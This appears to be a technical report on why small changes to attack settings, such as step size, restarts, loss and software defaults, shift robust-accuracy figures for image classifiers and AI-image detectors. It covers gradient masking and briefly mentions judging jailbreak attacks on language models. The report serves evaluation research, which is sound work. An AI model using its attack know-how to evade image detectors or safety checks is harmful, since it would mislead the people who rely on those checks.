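# How small changes in attack method alter the results of adversarial robustness tests

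## What an adversarial robustness test measures

An adversarial robustness test measures how often a classifier makes mistakes when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The classifier may sort photographs by the object they show, or it may be an AI-image detector, which scores how likely it is that a generative model made or edited an image. The tester starts from images with known labels, changes each one slightly in a way intended to cause an error, and counts how many the classifier still gets right. Papers usually report the result as a single percentage, which depends on both the classifier and the attack, meaning the full procedure that produced the altered images, including its settings and code.

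### Scores, margins and budgets

A classifier with K classes computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, so an attack must make the margin negative to succeed.

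An AI-image detector usually returns a score between 0 and 1, which its user compares with a threshold. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a benchmark of seven commercial detectors, uses a threshold of 0.5. AI-generated images that score 0.98 and 0.55 both count as detected, although the first is 0.48 above the threshold and the second only 0.05. This difference matters only once somebody alters the images.

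An adversarial perturbation is a change someone makes to an input to cause an error. The change needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could swap the picture for another one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the distance between them and ε the perturbation budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use ε = 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This budget lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

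*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a much-reproduced example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a picture "panda". The researchers then moved the picture's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. A person can't see the change, but GoogLeNet relabelled the picture "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also reports.

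Such a small change can work because of its direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixel values. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up and the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero and mostly cancels, because some values raise the score while others lower it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the aligned change shifts the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one if all the weights are the same size.

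### How a computed attack searches

Real networks are not linear, so the tester has to search for a good direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the task as a maximisation. Among all changes δ within the budget, find the one that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label y, and θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name comes from descending the negative of the loss). Each step computes

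xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which applies the same repeated step, describes this as clipping the pixel values. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it can range from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection sets it to 108. The attack on the panda uses the same formula with a single step of size ε.

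PGD often begins at a random point within the budget. A random restart repeats the whole run from another such point, and the tester keeps the best result. The tester therefore has to choose a step size, a number of steps, a number of restarts and a loss, as well as ε. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) uses 20 steps of a tenth of ε each, just enough for a pixel to cross its permitted range once.

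The budget is part of what the test measures, because it sets which altered images count. Step size, number of steps and restarts determine only how thoroughly the tester searches for an altered image that fools the model, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to those settings. Carlini and colleagues remark that there are few reasonable assumptions under which an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

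### The figures that testers report

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. The two need not add up to 100%. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those, robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the tester attempted only the 900 images. The formula in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives 55% for the same run, because it divides by all 1,000 images and counts every misclassified one. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labeled the original image correctly. Attack goals also vary, and an attacker who needs one particular wrong label will normally succeed less often than one who accepts any error.

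The usual measure for detectors is the detection rate, the share of AI-generated images that score above the threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random AI-generated image above a random real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Demchenko and colleagues use it because the detectors they attack come without a threshold. Those detectors compress and rebuild an image with an image generator's autoencoder, and treat a close reconstruction as a sign that the image is AI-generated.

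Detection rate and AUC can give quite different results for the same experiment. If an edit lowers every AI image's score from 0.9 to 0.45 while every real photograph scores 0.1, the detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 100% to zero, but the AUC stays at 1.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack shows that the classifier gets an altered image within the budget wrong, and anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on that image. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical work on text classifiers, calls a successful attack "unambiguous evidence of vulnerability" and asks researchers to report failed attacks together with the search procedure used. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found no adversarial example for this input. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes the same point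 in its comparison of robustness measures, noting that an adversarial example may still be found later.

An adversarial robustness test is meant to measure worst-case accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of images for which no successful perturbation exists anywhere within the budget. Nobody can check every point in that region, so they count the images on which a set of strong attacks fails, and they state that this count is an upper bound on the true value. The best possible attack would break every image that the tester's attack broke, and it might also break some of the survivors. Apart from sampling error, measured robust accuracy can therefore overstate accuracy against the best attack but cannot understate it. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) applies the same logic to systems that verify where an image came from. A lower bound requires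 a mathematical proof, called a certificate.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would search for directly. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

The gap between the measured upper bound and true robust accuracy varies widely between classifiers. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained with a penalty on large output scores. One PGD run of 200 steps per image left robust accuracy at 39.0%. With 10,000 restarts and the same step size and number of steps, it fell to 5.0%. The first figure was accurate for a single run, but it overestimated worst-case accuracy on those images by at least 34 points. Mosbach and colleagues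 attributed this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial inputs still exist. Under the same change, the robust accuracy of a network trained throughout on adversarial examples fell only from 92.7% to 88.0%. A reader could not have determined from the single-run figures which classifier had the looser bound.

### Computed perturbations and plain edits

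The word "adversarial" has two meanings in tests of AI-image detectors. Demchenko and colleagues use it for perturbations computed from gradients separately for each image, and they treat compression and blurring as ordinary degradations that may happen to the image afterwards. Succinct Labs uses it for rotation, blur, noise, cropping and compression. These edits follow a fixed recipe that does not use any detector's internal details. The recipe has a mild and a strong version, which differ, for example, in JPEG quality (70 for mild and 50 for strong).

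Both usages are defensible, since in both cases someone changes an input to make a classifier err, but the results measure different things. A computed attack tries to approximate the worst case within a stated ε. A fixed recipe of blur and compression usually has no stated ε and doesn't search for the most damaging version, so its result describes average performance under one treatment that anyone with photo software can apply. If a detector withstands JPEG compression at quality 70, that is weak evidence that it will withstand quality 50 and almost no evidence that it will withstand a gradient attack. A failure at quality 70 is in one respect more worrying than a failure under a gradient attack, because exploiting it takes no expertise.

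### Where a method can change slightly

A tester can keep the name of an attack and still alter the procedure in four places.

- The search settings are the step size, the number of steps, the restarts, the starting point and the loss. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can make order-of-magnitude differences in attack success rates, and Croce and Hein name PGD's fixed step size as one reason why testers overestimate robustness.
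- The software matters because two libraries may offer an attack under one name with different defaults or different code. Cinà and colleagues found large performance gaps of this kind, often due to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.
- The processing of the image covers the resizing, cropping, rounding and format conversion between the attack and the classifier. PGD can produce pixel values with fractions, for example, while an ordinary 8-bit file stores only whole steps, so merely saving the image can change the perturbation.
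- The rule that counts a success can change the result even when every altered input stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a case from language models, where a second model judges whether an attacked model's output is harmful. Standard practice counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of the generated outputs. In one comparison, the attack that would have ranked best under that rule had the lowest success rate after a correction for the judge's false alarms.

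In this report, a change is small if it barely alters the description of the attack method, even if it greatly increases the computation. Going from 1 restart to 10,000 changes one setting, but with 200 steps per run it raises the work from 200 gradient steps per image to as many as two million. Changing a library's default loss may add no computation. A fair comparison has to separate these cases, because a change in the result is less surprising after ten thousand times the computation than after the same amount.

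### How large a difference has to be

Some movement between two tests is only chance. If the test images are a random sample, robust accuracy measured on them estimates a probability, and the usual 95% sampling error of such a proportion is

± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the measured share and n the number of images. For 1,000 images at 50%, the square root is about 0.016 and the error about 3 points either way. For 100 images it is about 10 points.

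| Images tested | Error when the share is 50% | Error when the share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | ± 10.6 points | ± 6.4 points |
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | ± 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point | ± 0.6 points |

The row for 85 images matches the size of the smallest image class in the Succinct Labs benchmark. The formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable for small samples with shares near 0% or 100%.

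These errors apply to a single measurement. If two tests use separate samples of 1,000 images and robust accuracy is around 50%, the error of the difference between their results is about 4.4 percentage points. It is usually smaller if both tests use the same images. If a tester adds restarts to the same run and keeps the best result, the extra restarts can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Any drop is then real for those images, and sampling error affects only how well it generalizes to others.

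By this measure, the 34-point drop that Mosbach and colleagues found on 1,000 images is far outside the noise, but a two-point gap between defences tested on separate samples of that size is little evidence that one is more robust. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but does not tighten the upper bound. With 10,000 images and one restart, Mosbach and colleagues could have estimated the 39% figure to within a point, but it would still have been at least 30 points too high.

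## Why a small change of method can have a large effect

Two effects could explain a drop of 34 points on the same 1,000 images, which sampling error cannot, and both can occur at once. First, a classifier adds up thousands of tiny pixel changes, and details of the attack can determine whether those changes reinforce or cancel each other. Second, the attack is a search, so a new setting may lead to a different result.

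### How pixel changes add up

Take a classifier that computes the score w · x + b, where x is a list of n pixel values, w a list of n weights and b a constant. It returns one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. A perturbation δ shifts the score by

w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

If no pixel may move by more than ε, each term can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. It does so when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

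ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses every sign and gets the same shift downwards. One gradient step finds this perturbation exactly, because the gradient of a linear score is w everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

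If each pixel instead gets an independent random sign, each term is +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| with equal probability, so the average shift is zero. The variances of the terms add up to ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), and the typical shift is the square root of that sum, ε‖w‖₂.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ thus measures how much the choice of signs matters. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (n = 150,528), it was 388 with weights of equal size. If the weights instead follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average size is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ. This makes ‖w‖₁ about 0.80σn and ‖w‖₂ about σ√n, so the ratio is about 0.80√n, or 310. Moving every pixel value by one brightness level in the right direction therefore shifts the score about as far as a typical change of 310 levels with random signs, which is more than the 255 levels between black and white in an 8-bit image.

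Goodfellow and colleagues also saw the difference between aligned and random changes in a nonlinear network. A network trained on ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of the images from their one-step attack. Training on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel only reduced this error to 86.2%, while training on the attack's images, which used the same ε, reduced it to 17.9%.

### What wrong signs cost

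Suppose something between the attack and the classifier reverses a random fraction q of the signs. The unchanged pixels contribute (1 − q)ε‖w‖₁ on average and the reversed ones subtract qε‖w‖₁, which leaves

(1 − 2q) · ε‖w‖₁

Reversing 10% of the signs removes 20% of the shift, and reversing 25% removes half. At 50%, the aligned part disappears and only the random shift of about ε‖w‖₂ remains. No pixel changes by more than before, so a tester who checks only the size of the perturbation will not notice the reversed signs.

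A one-pixel offset alone can weaken an attack this much. If the perturbation moves one pixel sideways relative to the weights, each weight is multiplied by the sign that the attacker computed for its neighbour. When neighbouring weights are uncorrelated, half of those signs are wrong, and in the 224-pixel example the shift falls to about 1/310 of its original size. When neighbouring weights are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a share ρ of the shift remains on average. An offset therefore weakens the attack much less when the weights form smooth patterns than when they form fine-grained ones. It may also weaken attacks on convolutional networks less than this model suggests, because these networks apply the same small filters at every position.

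It also matters which signs are wrong, because an error on a small weight reduces the shift only slightly. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) measured this in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, using 1,000 images for each of three networks, which classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the large photograph collection ImageNet. Correct signs for the 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients were enough to produce a misclassification rate of about 70%. This is unsurprising under the linear model. If the weights are normally distributed, the largest 30% in absolute value account for 58% of ‖w‖₁, so an attack with the correct signs for those weights and random signs for the rest would still achieve more than half of the full shift on average.

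### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

In a deep network the gradient changes from one point to the next, so the signs that work best at the original image may not work best a short distance away. How much this matters depends on the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the linear result to slightly curved boundaries, measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length instead of the largest pixel change. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length is perpendicular to a flat boundary, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to cross it. If an attacker may search only a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(d/m). Fawzi and colleagues proved that both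 results hold approximately as long as the boundary's curvature is small compared with m/d divided by the distance to the boundary.

They then tested the prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 random samples for each. For subspaces containing between 1% and 25% of all dimensions, the average perturbation length needed was at most 10% above the prediction. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length, which can still be too faint to see. Restricting an attacker to a small share of the directions therefore weakens the attack far less than preventing any choice among them.

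This is good evidence that the linear picture works close to an image. In the cross-sections Fawzi and colleagues plotted, the boundary was nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. They did not measure the curvature itself, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows several less regular cross-sections through a single image. The boundary is strongly curved in some, flat in another, and very far away in one taken along random directions.

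The linear prediction fails further from the image. In a linear two-class model, raising ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels makes the aligned shift 16 times as large, so errors should climb towards 100%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that a one-step attack on an ImageNet classifier caused errors on only about 63% to 69% of images over that range. The single step follows the gradient at the starting point, which becomes a poor guide over longer distances. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this attack was designed for speed and that several smaller steps within the same ε give better results.

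Curvature also makes a point's distance from the decision boundary a less reliable guide to how often simple edits such as noise cause errors. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) gives an example with two points, one much closer to a curved boundary than the other. Noise causes errors equally often at both because the boundary bends differently around them. A tester therefore cannot multiply a result for computed attacks by a fixed factor to get the result for noise.

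Researchers also disagree about why the vulnerability exists. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted but argues for another, based on how the decision boundary tilts relative to the data. The derivation above does not depend on which explanation is right, because it only compares two perturbations of the same linear score. It does not show how far the score has to move before the answer changes.

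### Why many images can cross the threshold together

Robust accuracy is the fraction of images that stay on the correct side of a threshold under attack, so a small shift in scores can change it a lot. Suppose the images' margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and an attack lowers every margin by the same amount s. The model then misclassifies every image whose original margin was below s.

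| Shift s | Share misclassified | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | |
| 1.5 | 31% | 24 points |
| 2.5 | 69% | 38 points |
| 3.5 | 93% | 24 points |
| 4.5 | 99% | 6 points |

Each row adds the same amount of shift, but the error rate rises by anywhere from 6 to 38 points. For small changes, the increase in the error rate is the added shift times the density of margins at the current shift. Here the density peaks at 0.4, so an extra shift of 0.1 near the middle adds 4 points. If the standard deviation were 0.25 instead of 1, increasing the shift from 1.5 to 2.5 would raise the error rate from 2% to 98%.

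An attack that lowers margins by 2.5 causes errors on 69% of the images. If a random fifth of its signs are reversed, then by the rule for wrong signs the shift falls to 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, which causes errors on only 31%. The tester would then report robust accuracy of 69% instead of 31%, although the classifier, the images and ε are the same.

Real margins need not follow a normal distribution, but they can cluster. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a large portion of training and test images lies close to the decision boundary after training. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) plots the distances of 1,000 training images to the boundary at several stages of training, because averages give limited information. For a robustness test, the important part of such a plot is the number of images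 whose distance to the boundary is close to the distance the attack can cover.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting errors at every ε as a curve, which shows where that crowding occurs. Testing at a single ε can even give the wrong ranking of two classifiers. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) states that, for any two sets of ε values with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every ε in the first set and the other at every ε in the second. This result shows that reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

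The data can also place images near the boundary without making the task any harder. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares two perfect linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over all pixel values from 0 to 1. If the label depends on whether one particular pixel exceeds 0.5, an attacker can change the answer for a share 2ε of inputs. If the label depends on whether the sum of all d pixels exceeds d/2, the share is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For ε = 8/255 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 6% for the single-pixel rule and at least 92% for the sum rule. Real images are not evenly spread over all pixel values, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

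### How a search can miss an error that exists

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the best perturbation. For a deep network, PGD has to search for it by taking steps that increase the loss. The search can stop at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though higher values exist elsewhere within the budget. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima in networks trained with penalties on their output scores.

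An attack that takes T steps of size α from the original image can't move any pixel by more than Tα. With a budget of ε = 8, ten steps of 0.5 move a pixel by at most 5, so the attack tests only a budget of 5. A random start can require more movement, because a pixel that begins at one edge of its allowed range must travel 2ε to reach the other. On a linear score, any step size works equally well once Tα is at least 2ε. If step size still matters above that threshold, the loss must be nonlinear.

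Very large steps cause a different problem. Along the attack direction, write the gain in loss after a step of length α as

aα − ½cα²

where a is the slope at the current point and c measures how quickly the slope falls. The gain is largest at α = a/c. A step twice that long gains nothing, and a longer one lowers the loss. *SORA* (2026) uses a quadratic approximation of this kind to choose the step size for adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples. Since a and c vary between images and along the path, no fixed step size can be best everywhere.

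A fixed step size can also keep the search from settling. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process images and text, tracked the loss for five samples. After 100 to 200 steps of fixed size, the loss oscillated so much that the attack alternated between success and failure, while gradually shrinking the steps gave a stable result. In such a run, stopping at step 180 instead of 190 can change the outcome, unless the software keeps the best image found so far. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that many implementations returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

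More steps do not guarantee a stronger attack. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps do not give better results. Their version of PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. When progress slows, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found, so it searches widely at first and refines the result later.

### Gradients that vanish when the classifier is confident

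The usual loss for PGD is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the margin. Differentiating the loss gives

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the margin

The gradients of the loss and the margin lie along the same line, so following the loss gradient lowers the margin, as intended. The factor 1 − p affects only the size of the loss gradient, and is 0.007 at a margin of 5, 0.00005 at 10 and about 0.000000002 at 20.

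In exact arithmetic this would not matter to PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient value, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so 1 − p becomes zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. At somewhat smaller margins, rounding errors can give some pixels the wrong sign, so the factor 1 − 2q applies again.

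Rescaling a classifier's scores can change a test result without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Multiplying all the class scores by 100 turns a margin of 2 into 200, but the highest score stays the highest. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect in reverse on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. With its original scores, nearly all gradient values were zero and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the scores by a constant, robust accuracy under the same 100-step attack was much lower.

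A tester can avoid the problem by choosing a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. On the same models, the plain margin loss performed up to 21% worse than this version and never more than 5% better. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but first rescale the scores so that the gap between the top two has a chosen size t. With two classes, the gradient is then proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest near t = 1.28, where the relative rounding error is smallest.

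Yu and colleagues regard these numerical errors as a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment supports this view for very confident classifiers. Numerical errors can't be the whole explanation, since a search with perfectly accurate gradients can still stop at a local maximum.

### Gradient masking

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that mask gradients and identified three causes of the masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the same three.

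- Shattered gradients occur when part of the classifier has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds pixel values, its output stays constant between jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.
- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network. Each gradient then describes one random version of the classifier, and the next evaluation uses another.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often occur when a defence passes an image through many network evaluations in a row. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, about one part in 10¹⁵ is left.

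Small changes in method can undo the masking. For shattered gradients, Pintor and colleagues recommend replacing the derivative of the problematic part with that of a function that returns its input unchanged. For random defences, they recommend averaging the loss over many random draws. Either change affects only a few lines of code but can make a directionless search effective. The same changes should make little difference on a classifier without masking.

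Masking is easier to suspect than to rule out. One check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. The attacker can then turn the picture into any other, including one from another class, so an adversarial input exists. If the attack still fails, its search is faulty. Pintor and colleagues use this test along with five others, and warn that a stronger attack may still succeed even when none of the six detects a problem. Many researchers have relied on a different list of five typical signs of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that these signs miss some existing cases, so their absence does not rule out masking.

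Gradient measurements are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found smaller input gradients and less stable attack directions in classifiers trained by reinforcement learning than in conventionally trained ones. Small gradients could mean that the classifier is robust because its score changes slowly around an image, or that the attack can no longer use the gradients to find a good direction. Distinguishing the two requires a search that does not depend on those gradients.

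### What random restarts can change

Random restarts give a search more chances to avoid poor local maxima. For one image and one set of attack settings, let p now stand for the chance that a single run from a random starting point finds an adversarial example. If every point within the budget is equally likely as a start, p is the share of that region from which PGD ends in an error. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ʳ. The chance of at least one success is

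1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If one run of an attack has a 0.05% chance of succeeding on an image, the chance that at least one of 10,000 restarts succeeds is 99.3%. A test with one run would almost certainly count the image as robust, even though it is vulnerable.

Because p varies between images, a test can look finished when it is not. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 correctly classified images, p is 0.9 for 500 images and 0.0005 for 300, and the other 200 have no adversarial example within the budget.

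| Restarts | Chance of success when p = 0.0005 | Expected robust accuracy over all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 49.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 48.5% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 20.2% |

The result falls by little more than a point between 10 and 100 restarts, then by another 28 points with more restarts. A tester who stopped at 100 could reasonably conclude that the result had converged. But if 100 restarts all fail on one image, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of p, the chance that a single restart succeeds, above about 3%.

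Mosbach and colleagues found evidence that, for some images, only PGD runs from a good starting point reach a high loss. They recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual digits and marked the value −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Above this value, the correct label has a probability below 0.1, so one of the nine other digits must have a higher probability. Restarts matter less where most runs end at similar values. Mądry and colleagues reported such similar values in 2017, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recounts that they took them as a sign that PGD approximates the worst case well.

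For small p, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−rp), so the chance of success depends mainly on the product rp. A different step size or loss that raises p from 0.0005 to 0.005 has about the same effect as running ten times as many restarts. With 1,000 restarts, it would raise the chance of success from 39% to over 99% without adding computation. If p is exactly zero under the chosen settings, no number of restarts will help, even if an adversarial example exists.

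### What theory can and cannot predict

By these calculations, a tester should expect a small change of method to have a large effect when many margins lie close to the shift that the attack achieves, when the perturbation depends on fine detail that later processing can disturb, or when rp is around 1 for many images. The effect is smallest when the attack breaks every image with plenty of shift to spare, because a slightly weaker version will also break them all, or when no perturbation within the budget can cause an error, because a better search will not find one.

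Predicting the size of the effect would require the margins, the curvature and the value of p for the particular classifier. Nobody knows these before running attacks, and p changes with the attack settings. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) derives bounds for attacks that alter only a few pixels and notes a similar limit. Its bounds cover single steps and assume a smooth loss, but common networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bounds explain the measurements but do not predict them.

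Watching an attack as it runs does not reliably show how robust a network is. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, the average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar even when robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the first error distinguished these networks more clearly, but counting those steps is close to measuring robust accuracy directly. The networks were small and the images simple, so the result may not carry over to larger networks.

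Ding and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining the effects of changes to the data. They altered images in ways that kept their meaning, then trained new networks on the altered sets. Robust accuracy differed significantly, although ordinary accuracy was comparable. They examined several possible causes, including the distance between classes and the capacity of the network, but reported no definitive explanation.

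Theory often does not settle whether a change will make an attack stronger or weaker. Random noise lowers some margins and raises others, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that it often reduces the classifier's loss instead of increasing it. The effect of step size is just as ambiguous. Croce and Hein compared three step sizes on 43 models and found that standard PGD most often did best with steps of ε/4. Steps of 2ε, which are large enough to move a pixel across its whole permitted range at once, were best mainly on models with masked gradients.

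## Experiments that vary the attack's settings

Theory cannot predict how an attack's settings affect measured robust accuracy, but researchers can measure the effect directly. They keep the classifier, the images and the budget ε fixed, change the settings and compare the resulting accuracies. Any difference beyond chance variation between runs must then come from the settings. If only one setting changed, researchers can attribute the difference to that setting.

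### A defence that failed under a longer search

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed several training methods that act on a classifier's logits (its class scores). Logit squeezing penalises large scores. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of randomly paired training images, and adversarial logit pairing does the same for an image and its adversarial version. The first two take little extra compute because they need no adversarial examples during training.

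Mosbach and colleagues tested these methods later that year. They used PGD to attack eight networks that classify handwritten digits, with 1,000 test images and ε = 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The first column of results below uses the default settings of the time. The table leaves out two networks trained on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial images.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
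|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The network trained with logit squeezing lost 65.6 points in all, 34 of them to restarts alone. The other 31.6 points may be due to the larger step size, the greater number of steps, or both.

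Mosbach and colleagues also varied those two settings separately and plotted the results as heatmaps. They concluded that the default was worse than a larger step size with more steps. It may not be possible to credit each setting with its own share of the 31.6 points, because a larger step may help only when the attack has enough steps to use it.

The default attack could already move most pixels far enough, so limited reach explains little of the drop. Forty steps of 2.55 add up to 102 brightness levels, so from the original image the attack could move any pixel to its limit of 76.5. A random start can place a mid-grey pixel up to 153 levels from the far limit, which 40 steps cannot cover. But most pixels in these digits are close to black or white and can move in only one direction, so their permitted range is about 76.5 levels wide.

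The larger step probably helped because a step of 50 takes a black pixel across its permitted range in two moves, so the attack jumps between distant points instead of climbing gradually. Such jumps could plausibly escape the many local maxima that Mosbach and colleagues found in these networks.

Switching to a different attack lowered accuracy less than changing PGD's settings did. In one run, the logit-squeezing network was still 54.1% accurate against SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the loss at random nearby points.

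### The adversarially trained network as a control

Across the same three attacks, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by only 7.2 points, so the drop from 70.6% to 5.0% does not mean that enough computation breaks any classifier at this ε. The default attack already broke the network with ordinary training on every image, so stronger settings could not lower its accuracy further. The large drop therefore depended on both the settings and the kind of network, as one would expect from gradient masking.

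The control is imperfect because the two networks differ in more than masking. Adversarial training can also remove adversarial examples from within the budget, leaving fewer for a better search to find. The adversarially trained network was also trained on PGD with 40 steps of 2.55, the same settings as the default test. Some of its 7.2-point loss may come from an attack it wasn't trained on, in which case the contrast with logit squeezing understates the effect of masking.

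The restarts also changed the apparent effect of adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training, from a 1.4-point gain in robust accuracy under the default attack to a 2.3-point loss after 10,000 restarts. Both differences are within the sampling error for two separate sets of 1,000 images, so neither ranking is reliable.

### When the ranking changes

On CIFAR-10, the attack's settings changed which defence looked best. Mosbach and colleagues again tested eight networks on 1,000 images, here with ε = 16, twice the usual budget.

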